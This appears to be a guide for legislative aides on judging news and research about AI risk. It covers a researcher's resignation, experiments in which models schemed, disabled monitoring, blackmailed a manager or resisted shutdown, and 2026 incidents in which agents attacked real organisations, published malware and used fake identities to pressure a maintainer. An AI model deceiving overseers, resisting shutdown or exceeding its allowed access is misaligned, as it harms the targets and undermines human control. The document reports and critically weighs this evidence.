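Reporters and editors choose stories that are new, surprising and easy to explain, and sources know this. For example, a source may offer an exclusive to one outlet, which gives the story more prominence in return, as Axios did with Penta's survey. The disadvantage is that rival reporters see the material only after readers have formed a first impression of it. An outlet that gets an exclusive on a preprint may have a day or two to find an expert who can judge it.

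Leaks tend to reveal information that somebody wanted to hide. On September 4, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, and that company officials had known for weeks. Irwin's newsletter led with the story the same day. The public might never have heard about the hijacking without the leak, so leaks are valuable. But the leaker chooses what to release and when, and people have little reason to leak an uneventful test.

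Newsletters prefer new findings, which makes it hard to learn from them how often something happens. Suppose another team repeats the test in the invented preprint about the office log, and the one model that misbehaved switches off the log in 2 of 100 runs instead of 12. Few newsletters would report the second result, so an aide who relies on them will probably remember 12 percent.

Reporters also need a line they can quote, and technical reports rarely contain one. METR published its report on the Hugging Face break-in nine days before Irwin's issue came out, but Irwin quoted two essays about the incident instead. In one, Cotra, who had worked on the investigation, wrote that it felt like "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. In the other, the writer Dwarkesh Patel described three "secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI. According to Irwin, these posts got Sen. Bernie Sanders's attention.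 Cotra's figure is a personal impression of one incident, and there is no scale for measuring how close an incident came to a takeover. An aide who wanted to know what the agents did needed to read METR's report.

The time of publication also affects whether a finding gets covered. Semafor's Washington newsletter comes out on weekdays, and Irwin's weekly issue went out at midday on a Friday. Anthropic's October post about its models' safety incidents appeared on a Friday evening, too late for either newsletter that week. The company may simply have finished it then, and Axios covered it anyway, but a smaller disclosure might have got no coverage. Aides can catch such posts by checking the main developers' websites on Monday morning.

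### Jacob Coxon's resignation

By late summer 2026, Congress had shown limited interest in AI agents breaking into other people's computers. Irwin reported on September 4 that 20 representatives had signed a letter asking for hearings, but that no committee seemed to be planning one. Capitol Hill staff politely dismissed Irwin's questions.

On Tuesday, September 8, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned. In seven posts, he wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, that neither was acting responsibly, and that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. He said senior people expressed more fear in private than to the press. He was optimistic that companies could coordinate, but thought preventing a global race might take costly measures such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

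The posts contained no experiments, data or internal documents, and the only incident they mentioned, the attack on Hugging Face, was already public. Coxon specialised in pretraining, the first stage of training a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. That put him in a good position to judge how fast models were improving, but less clearly qualified him to judge whether people could control them.

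Coxon did offer testimony about his colleagues, and some of them confirmed it that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that he himself put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Another team leader at the company agreed, adding that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. This is good evidence that serious people at Anthropic hold the belief. Both leaders work on safety, though, and people who choose that work may worry more than their colleagues do. Their agreement also doesn't establish that the belief is right, since neither gave a calculation that an outsider could examine.

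By Wednesday morning more than 100 million people had seen the posts, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press story. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) told Axios readers that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". They still thought members of Congress should know about them, because insiders see models that the public does not, and dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly worried for months. They also mentioned critics' accusations of hype and regulatory capture, and explained further down that nobody was warning of an imminent threat. Telling readers that a claim cannot be checked is unusually candid for a newsletter, but an aide who saw only the headline would have missed that caveat.

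Some details changed slightly as the story spread. Axios opened by reporting that all three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade", but Hubinger's estimate was for the next ten years. Fortune's headline referred to what Coxon saw in three years "at the lab", but those years covered two companies, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Solender also reported that Coxon gave up his equity by leaving. That supports his sincerity, though someone who leaves after four months may not have earned much equity.

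Companies and campaigners quickly used the attention. On September 9 OpenAI publicly called for mandatory national safety rules and emailed congressional offices asking them to act. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, said in its press release *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch* that Coxon had pointed to recent incidents as a warning of the risks ahead. He had called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot, but his point was that it had made agreements between American labs more feasible. A week later, the coalition cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" in its letter, published by ARI, as one reason for the Senate to legislate. The letter didn't name them, so readers could not tell how many contained new facts.

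Coxon told CBS in an interview that AI development did not look very different from *Terminator*, and CBS News introduced its story, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026), with that line. *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* was the second issue in two days that The Information's paid AI newsletter devoted to him.

### What Congress did with the warning

Reuters reporter Courtney Rozen wrote on September 10 that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings by AI company employees and included lawmakers who seldom enter the debate. By September 11, according to Solender, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, most of them Democrats. Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Sen. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan AI committee. Rep. Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch"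 in AI systems, and Sanders repeated the plan to ban superintelligence that he had announced five days before Coxon resigned.

Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and asked for answers by October 1. This was probably the most useful response because it sought facts about an event that investigators could document.

The most sceptical reply came from a ranking member (the senior minority-party member of a committee), who spoke to Solender anonymously. "I think he's wrong," the lawmaker said of Coxon, adding that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker supported a special AI committee because it would be "a waste" for their own staff to spend time learning the subject in depth. Distrust of extreme predictions is reasonable, but neither the distrust nor the alarm tested Coxon's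 claim. The posts contained no findings to examine, though METR's report, by then two weeks old, did.

The difference between the two responses is the clearest sign in this episode of how news selection affects what Congress responds to. METR's investigation described what AI agents had done, and it led to some letters and requests for hearings. A set of posts with no new evidence brought dozens of members into the debate within three days. Congress was in recess for most of both periods, so the calendar does not explain the difference well. The earlier incidents had probably prepared members to take Coxon seriously, and OpenAI's leaders had also issued warnings a few days before. Even so, the resignation gave reporters a person who had made a sacrifice and a sentence that was easy to repeat.

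On September 10 Gold reported in Semafor that the warnings had "jolted awake" some lawmakers, and that Sens. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had a safety bill "in-the-works" that they might introduce the following week. LaCasse (2026) retold the story for an association of privacy professionals in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. LaCasse wrote that, according to Semafor's sources, Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill, but Gold's article does not say that.

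The dates also rule out Coxon as the reason the sponsors started work on the bill, though he may have made them feel more urgency. Whitford's *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (MLex, 2026) reported on July 30 that Klobuchar and Thune planned to advance their bill immediately after the August recess. Thune told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Aides told Roll Call that it built on legislation the two senators had got through committee in the previous Congress (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

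Gold's September 10 headline described the bill as gaining momentum. The next morning, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that Sen. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had concerns about it. On September 14, Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, gave the details an aide would need. The senators were discussing a legal duty on developers to take reasonable precautions, government auditors to test their products, and a block on some state laws. House Speaker Mike Johnson called the industry's fears overstated, and President Trump called the issue a "hoax". By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

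### Using newsletters and chatbots without being misled

Newsletters are useful for learning which bills are moving and who objects to them. For an item about AI risk, an aide can also note whether it describes a test result, an incident or an opinion, and when the underlying event happened. Coxon's warning would be recorded as his opinion, along with his account of his colleagues' opinions. The Hugging Face attack would be an incident from July. Two weeks of headlines might produce only three or four entries.

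Chatbots can help an aide understand a paper, but the answer depends heavily on the question. An aide who asks whether AI models in the preprint about the office log disabled their monitoring may get a yes and the figure of 12 percent. An aide who asks how often each model did so, and under which instructions, is much more likely to learn that it happened only when the models were ordered to finish at any cost. Uploading the paper and requesting a page number for every figure is safer than asking about the paper by title. Checking those pages takes a few minutes and matters because researchers have found that chatbot summaries, like press releases, often overstate results.

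A chatbot that searches the web is also a poor way to check the news, because it may rely on the same articles. If an aide had asked one in mid-September why senators were writing an AI safety bill, the answer could easily have repeated LaCasse's account. Two chatbots that agree may both have drawn on it. Companies that build chatbots also have a stake in many AI findings, so aides should be especially careful with a chatbot's answer about a test of its maker's own model.

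A researcher can make misreporting less likely by sending the paper to several reporters a few days ahead, with the name of a well-informed critic, so that they have time to check it, though giving one reporter an exclusive may win more prominence. The researcher should also write a quotable sentence about the finding, because otherwise someone else will. For the invented preprint, it could be "One of five models switched off its log in 12 of 100 runs, and only when we ordered it to finish at any cost."

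## Weighing one striking experiment against the body of evidence

Briefings and newsletters keep returning to a few experiments in which AI models misbehaved in ways that are easy to picture. In three of the best known, models deceived their supervisors, blackmailed a manager and stopped a computer from shutting them down. These results are genuine, and they come from scenarios that researchers wrote for the experiments. Other researchers have since changed the wording of some of these tests and found very different rates of misbehaviour. In July 2026, the public learned that AI agents had attacked real organisations, which changed the argument about staged experiments again.

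### Why one case outlasts an average

Evidence is mixed on the common claim that politicians prefer anecdotes to statistics. In *Communicating Evidence-Based Information on Cancer Prevention to State-Level Policy Makers* (2011), Brownson and colleagues randomly assigned 291 state legislators, legislative staff and officials one of four briefs on breast cancer screening. Each brief either told a story or focused on data, and used either state or local figures. Readers rated all four as understandable and credible. Staff found the story with state figures the most useful, while legislators preferred the data with state figures.

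A striking experiment may outweigh a body of evidence more because it is easier to remember than because readers prefer stories. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) gave members of the public either a statistic about a set of product reviews or a story about a single review, then measured their beliefs immediately and a day later. After a day, the statistic's effect on beliefs had fallen by 73 percent and the story's by 32 percent. An aide who reads a paper one day and briefs the member the next will tend to report the story rather than the statistic.

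In *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts*, a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Freling and colleagues (2020) found that anecdotes persuade people more than statistics do mainly when the subject is emotionally engaging, such as a severe threat to health. None of this research used findings about AI, but a machine that resists being switched off is probably engaging enough to have the same effect.

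AI experiments are also more persuasive than ordinary anecdotes because each attaches a percentage to a story. "The model blackmailed its manager in 96 percent of runs" describes the results of running one scenario a hundred times, though it sounds like a statistic about AI models in general.

### Deception, blackmail and shutdown

In December 2024 Apollo Research, the testing group whose work ControlAI uses in its pitch, tested leading models on six staged tasks. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes their usual pattern. The model received a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and an instruction to pursue it because "nothing else matters". It then found information suggesting that its developers wanted something different, and that it could protect its goal by acting unethically, such as by disabling a mechanism that monitored it.

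Five models schemed in at least one task, but the rates varied widely between models and tasks, and some were low. According to OpenAI's system card for o1, one of the five, the model tried to switch off its monitoring in 5 percent of runs when it had been told that nothing mattered except its goal and had reason to expect a shutdown. Apollo thought such behaviour unlikely to lead to a catastrophe, because o1 was not a capable enough agent, but added that its tests were not designed to measure that risk. A parliamentarian who kept ControlAI's clipping about ChatGPT "scheming" would not guess that the word could refer to a result this infrequent, obtained under those conditions.

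The blackmail scenario first drew attention in May 2025, in Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models. In June, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), also from Anthropic, extended it to 16 models from several developers. Each model managed email for a fictional company and could work out from the messages that a manager planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair 96 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80 percent of the time. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced Claude Opus 4's rate to 37 percent.

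The Anthropic team wrote that it had seen no evidence of this behaviour in real use. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the team also acknowledged in the supplementary material that the scenario closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The main paper used stronger language, describing models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals".

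Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the shutdown tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosopher's review of the arguments, explains the version that Schlatter and colleagues published in 2026. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, and partway through each learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

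An advocacy handout for Congress, *AI Safety Briefing* (Torres, 2026), gives a different number. It says the strongest OpenAI model blocked its own shutdown "in 79 out of 100 tests", despite a clear instruction to allow it. This combines two results from Palisade's first report, in 2025. The model, o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs when it had one. Both figures are worth a legislator's attention, but the handout pairs the larger one with the more alarming condition. It also introduces its list of incidents by saying that the AI systems developed these behaviours without being instructed to. That is roughly right for the shutdown test, but it would be a poor description of Apollo's tasks.

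### What happened when the wording changed

Palisade itself tried clearer instructions. Thorstad reports that a line in the user's message telling models to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in xAI's Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2 percent.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports almost the reverse, that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 percent under stricter instructions. The results probably differ because of where Palisade put the instruction. Models resisted more when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, than when it was in the user's message. A briefer could therefore quote either 2 percent or 97 percent for the same model and nearly the same instruction.

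A team at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The team was stricter than Palisade and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. Each version had 1,000 runs:

- With no advance instruction about shutdown, the model failed to comply in 93 percent of runs.
- When the user's message asked it to allow shutdown, it failed in 16 percent.
- When the message made clear that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, it never failed. It also complied every time when the message added that a newer model would replace it.

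Under the clearest wording, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not resist either. The DeepMind team read Gemini's written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction came first. A desire to survive would have been a strange explanation for the behavior of a model that accepted its own replacement. The team still thought the original result pointed to a real danger, because users cannot foresee how a model will interpret an unclear instruction.

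A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which offers courses on AI safety, then checked both claims on o4-mini with 100 runs each. Palisade's wording produced resistance in about 15 percent of runs. Palisade had reported 23 percent, but a gap of that size is not surprising with so few runs. DeepMind's wording produced no resistance. The replication is small and covers only one model, but it is the kind of check an aide would hope to see, because someone with no stake in either result reproduced both.

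"None" needs some care. If a model misbehaves zero times in 100 runs, its true rate in that test could still be as high as about 3 percent. After 1,000 clean runs the ceiling is about 0.3 percent. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of runs.)

Palisade's researchers accept that unclear instructions may play a part but say these "can't be the whole explanation". Other critics of the DeepMind analysis make a better objection. They argue that the worry was always that a model would work out that being switched off prevents it from finishing its task, and would act on that, which doesn't require a survival instinct. Gemini's reasoning fit this pattern exactly. A firm instruction fixes the case somebody anticipated, but there may be many other harmful shortcuts that nobody has thought to forbid.

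Defenders of the DeepMind analysis answer that a model which obeys a plain-language limit is much easier to keep safe than one with its own goals. So the disagreement is mostly about whether people can write the right limits in advance. The shutdown tests could not settle that, because the researchers already knew which limit to write.

### The criticism from the UK institute

In a July 2025 critique, Summerfield and colleagues, who all then worked at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers who were fond of a chimpanzee recorded its best moments and overlooked the cues they were giving it. The critique argues that many scheming papers rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe models in language suited to people.

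A famous anecdote comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which described the model hiring a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely telling the worker it was blind. People who retell the story usually leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the site for the model, which could not use the web itself.

The point about control conditions is the most useful for an aide. In one well-known paper, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. The paper presented this as a warning about models that hide their abilities, but it could equally show that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing conflicting instructions with a harmless story. If a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better, it may waver between them. This behavior is harmless, but its structure resembles that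 of some of the shutdown results.

The criticism of words like "wanted" applies well beyond academic papers. A model that wrote a threatening email in a story about an office has shown that it can write one. It is much less clear that the model "wanted" to survive, because it may have been playing a role, as a harmless actor can convincingly play a gangster.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports evidence for and against this criticism. Google DeepMind researchers found that scheming fell to almost nothing when they removed language stressing how important the model's goal was, and that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts. But researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found models protecting other models from shutdown in tests that they said contained no such language. Their result weakens the claim that a dramatic instruction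 is always the cause.

Summerfield and colleagues wanted better experiments because they took the risk of scheming seriously. They did not argue in their critique that scheming was impossible, or even unlikely in future models. They also credited the field with sharing its code and data, which let researchers reanalyze and replicate the shutdown results within months.

Thorstad also objects that the shutdown research was one study of one task, that the task involved no serious harm, and that after the clearer instructions, one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the problem. These are good reasons not to infer that a future model would resist shutdown during a catastrophe, but weaker reasons to ignore the study, because a user of Grok 4 would have been dealing with that one model.

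### The synthesis of early 2026

For a legislator who wants to know what most researchers conclude from all this, the broadest synthesis is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and outside specialists reviewed the drafts. Bengio, who chaired it, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but the writing team had wide discretion, and the report describes disagreement among experts about how likely such outcomes are.

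Bengio and colleagues reported that AI models had disabled simulated oversight in laboratory experiments, for example when told to reach a goal "at all costs", and had then made false statements about it. Models did not do such things consistently in deployment, and in the laboratory they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the AI systems of the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to tell whether the early signs would lead to such a risk.

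They also said such a disaster would require three conditions: a model with sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gave it the opportunity. The blackmail experiment mainly tests the second condition, in an environment the researchers set up. An aide can check any new finding against these three conditions, and most findings will provide evidence on only one or two.

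A synthesis is deliberately slow, and parts of this one aged quickly. It describes agents that reliably failed at long tasks, but later in 2026 Anthropic described four attacks on real organisations in which its models had worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours. One of the attacks happened in January, before the synthesis came out, but Anthropic did not find it until August, so the experts could not have considered it.

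### Real targets in the summer of 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had done it. Hugging Face had already gone to the police. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit vulnerable software when they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The immediate consequences were limited.

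OpenAI attributes the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable unreleased research model. It says in its technical report that the actions were an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test, and that it had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The same report lists unexpected behaviour by agents inside OpenAI's own systems in May and early July, so the breach had precursors.

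Observers told Booth that this was the first real case of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve that term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, so this case does not meet their definition, because OpenAI regained control. An aide who hears that "loss of control has already happened" should ask which definition the speaker is using.

Anthropic then disclosed four incidents of its own, also during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models attacked real organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the environment as a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real.

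Anthropic first called these events closer to operational failures and suggested that the models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones. It later withdrew that explanation for Mythos 5. When its researchers reran the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. But they found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, and they thought the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

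Press accounts have already blurred these conditions. In November, 26 members of the House, seven of them Republicans, launched a caucus on AI safety, and their press release cited the Hugging Face breach as a reason. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, writes that Anthropic's models "also broke out of testing environments". Anthropic says its own side left the environments open. The difference matters for legislation because a rule requiring secure test environments would directly address that lapse, while a model that can break out of a secure environment is a harder problem.

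### The UK institute's own incident

On July 28, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity test. It had run one challenge 122 times using seven models, with internet access on and the developers' safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

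Even these numbers can be summarized accurately in several ways. Agents misbehaved in 8 percent of all runs. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3 percent), and the other five models in none of their combined 44. AISI adds that most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. In some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules, but agents also misbehaved when the prompt was sound.

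AISI wrote that it had never seen autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly, without specific prompting, in the real-world". A year earlier, the institute's own researchers had complained about contrived scenarios and leading instructions. The two positions are compatible, because the researchers had asked for evidence that did not depend on a scripted scenario, and some had now turned up by accident.

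The institute then replayed the incident in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, although the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

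This weakens a common defence of AI models, that they misbehave in tests only because they can tell the tests are not real. If a model also reasons that it is in a simulation when the targets are real, that reasoning is a poor excuse for its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a test. The replays are also simulations, however, so they are more useful for explaining this incident than for predicting future ones.

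### Which warnings proved fair

The earlier experiments suggested that a model under pressure to finish a task may cause harm and deceive people without anyone asking it to, and models did both in the summer of 2026. An aide who had dismissed Apollo's 5 percent figure as an artefact of odd prompts would have been less prepared than one who had written "possible, rate unknown" beside it.

They were a poorer guide to why the summer's attacks happened. Live Science's headline had suggested a possible "survival drive", and the best-known stories were about models saving themselves. None of the published investigations attributes the attacks to self-preservation. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all trace them to the pursuit of an assigned task, which is close to DeepMind's explanation of the shutdown results. DeepMind's remedy was less successful. Anthropic's prompts did not say which systems were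 off limits, and AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary, which is the critics' point about limits that nobody thought to write. When Anthropic's researchers added signs that an attack was unauthorised, another model, Opus 4.7, attacked much less often, but Mythos 5 hardly responded to the hints it was given.

Broad testing did no better than the vivid experiments, since a reassuring average covers only the situations that the testers thought of. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe because Anthropic had never tried an exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no permitted solution. AISI had also tested whether two 2026 models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage safety research. Neither did so spontaneously, but AISI cautioned that the models may have recognised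 the evaluation and that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios. Opus 4.7 was one of the models that attacked a real company.

Newer models have improved on some of these tests, but not enough to settle the question. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. In every case the later models first described the environment as simulated, which it was, so Anthropic is unsure how much the 30 percent means. AISI (2026) argues that the issue matters beyond testing, because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised.

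### Three rates for one model

An invented example shows how a model's rate of blackmail can correctly be described as very high, very low or unknown. Suppose a laboratory tests one model in 50 scenarios, running each one 100 times. In the first scenario, the model runs an office's email, learns that a manager will replace it, and finds something embarrassing about that manager. It blackmails the manager in 96 of the 100 runs. It makes a threat in 3 runs of a second scenario, in 1 run of a third, and in none of the runs of the other 47.

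The model made threats in 96 percent of runs in the first scenario and in 2 percent (100 of 5,000) across all 50 scenarios. The second figure, which a critic of the research will prefer, is no more natural a measure than the first, because it depends on which scenarios the laboratory included. Adding 150 routine scenarios in which the model behaves perfectly would lower the average to 0.5 percent without making the model any less dangerous.

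The rate in deployment depends on how often customers put the model in a situation like the first one, and neither figure measures that. Suppose customers give it 10 million tasks a day. If one task in a million resembles that scenario closely enough to produce the same behaviour, there will be about 10 such tasks a day and roughly 3,500 threats a year. If one in a billion does, there will be three or four threats a year. The laboratory has not measured this share, which could be zero and may be very difficult to measure. Multiplying the 10 million tasks by 2 percent to get 200,000 threats a day would also be wrong, because most customers are not writing scenarios to tempt a model.

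Anthropic's figures on its own incidents follow a similar pattern. Mythos 5 behaved harmfully in about 80 percent of runs in the simulated copy. The company first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. It later searched about 481 million records from testing, training and other internal work, and found four incidents involving seven runs, or about one in 69 million. This last rate is so low partly because most records in the wider search gave a model no chance to attack anyone, and it covers several models rather than one. None of the three figures measures how often such behavior occurs when customers use the models.

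The table lists what a legislator could say about the invented model and also includes the Hugging Face breach as an example of an incident.

| Evidence | A fair sentence | A sentence that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| 96 of 100 runs in one scenario | "In a test designed to tempt it, this model resorted to blackmail 96 times out of 100." | "AI models blackmail people 96 percent of the time." |
| 100 of 5,000 runs across 50 scenarios | "The model made threats in 3 of the 50 situations tested, and nearly all of them came in one." | "The model is 98 percent safe." |
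| No measured rate in deployment | "Nobody has measured how often this happens when customers use the model." | "This has never happened outside a laboratory." |
| The Hugging Face breach | "AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a real company, and OpenAI had not intended it." | "AI agents are now out of control." |

The first sentence supports asking the developer whether it has fixed the behaviour and whether it tested variations it had not trained the model to handle. The second supports asking who chose the 50 scenarios. The third is the strongest argument for requiring developers to search their own records and report what they find, since Anthropic discovered its January incident only by looking again. The fourth supports requirements for secure testing more directly than any laboratory result does, because the failure happened in a test that was supposed to be sealed off.

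A single incident can also change what a legislator can accurately say about the experiments. Before July 2026, a cautious member could fairly have said that models did such things only in scenarios that researchers had written. That is now out of date, and offices should remove it from old talking points. The 96 percent figure in the blackmail study still comes from one fictional scenario from 2025, and the Hugging Face incident does not make it a measure of how often today's models would resort to blackmail.

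## Tracing a claim back to its source

By the time a member repeats a finding about AI, several people have usually reworded it, and small changes can add up to a different claim. An aide can normally get back to the original in an afternoon:

1. Find the first document. Search for the claim's most distinctive words in quotation marks, look for the earliest date, and follow each "according to" until it leads to the people who did the work or heard the words spoken.
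2. Find the sentence that the claim rests on. Copy it exactly, with the page number or the time in the recording.
3. Note how many models, systems or people the researchers tested, under what conditions, and compared with what.
4. Look for a dispute. Search for the claim together with words such as "clarification" or "misleading", and check whether the author has posted a correction or a newer version.
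5. Ask one person with no stake in the answer whether the sentence supports the claim.

The notes on the invented preprint about the office log would take five minutes. If a first document does not give the number tested, the conditions or the comparison, the aide should write "unknown", because a blank is easy to forget.

### How often summaries overstate research

Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists is already in the press release. Sumner and colleagues (2014), in the medical journal BMJ, collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the peer-reviewed paper behind it and with 668 news stories. Forty percent of the releases contained more direct advice than the paper did. Of the releases about correlations, 33 percent contained stronger claims about cause and effect than the paper,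 and of those about animal research, 36 percent went further in applying the results to people.

The news stories largely followed the releases. When a release overstated cause and effect, 81 percent of the stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it did not. The figures were 58 and 17 percent for advice, and 86 and 10 percent for animal research. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the releases misled reporters, who may have made some of the same mistakes on their own. Exaggerated releases did not clearly get more coverage, so universities seem to have gained little by exaggerating. The figures for AI companies' announcements could be better or worse, but an aide who stops at the blog post has probably not reached the original source.

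Chatbots add a similar problem, and six in ten policymakers in Penta's survey use AI at least daily. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific texts to see whether the summaries turned limited results into general ones. In the office log example, a summary would do this if it changed "one model switched off its log in 12 of 100 runs" to "AI models switch off their logs". Three of the models, including the one then behind ChatGPT, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Asking the models for accuracy did not solve the problem, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

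In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times higher in chatbot summaries than in summaries by human experts. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is a slight overstatement. If the human summaries overgeneralised 20 percent of the time, for example, the chatbots would do so about 55 percent of the time, which is less than three times as often. The models date from early 2025 or before, so an aide should not apply these rates to current ones. It still makes sense to check a chatbot's summary for missing numbers and for findings changed from the past tense to the present.

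### What Senator Warner said

On June 11, 2026, Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and did so "not in weeks but in hours". The tool was Anthropic's Mythos. Warner attributed the claim to Gen. Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command. Suppose a member wants to use the line in a speech later that month.

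Many of the articles lead back to The Economist, which on June 14 quoted what Warner had said at the hearing. *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence* (Huamani, 2026) links to the video of the hearing, which is the first public record. The earlier sources are a private conversation between Rudd and Warner and a test whose results are secret.

The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from the Information Technology Industry Council (whose institute had just taken aides to Austin), the Hudson Institute, the American Enterprise Institute and AI Now, a research group critical of the industry. None of them represented the NSA or Anthropic, so probably none could have confirmed or corrected the remark. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Warner made it while arguing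 for mandatory testing of advanced models before release.

### How the sentence changed

The Economist quoted Warner accurately but without caveats. About a week later, social media users turned the quotation into "NSA confirms a breach", as if an outsider had hacked the agency. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, replied on X that reading the line literally would be a mistake. Joshi thought the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out the caveats. This seems to have been an inference, since Joshi wrote "surely" and did not claim to have seen the test.

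Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* soon reported the inference as fact, stating that the testers had paired Mythos with "other defensive tools" in a simulated environment. Joshi had not written "defensive" or "simulated". The article also dated the test to June 11, the day of the hearing. The hearing began at 10 a.m., so the testers would have had to finish, and Rudd to tell Warner, before Warner spoke that day.

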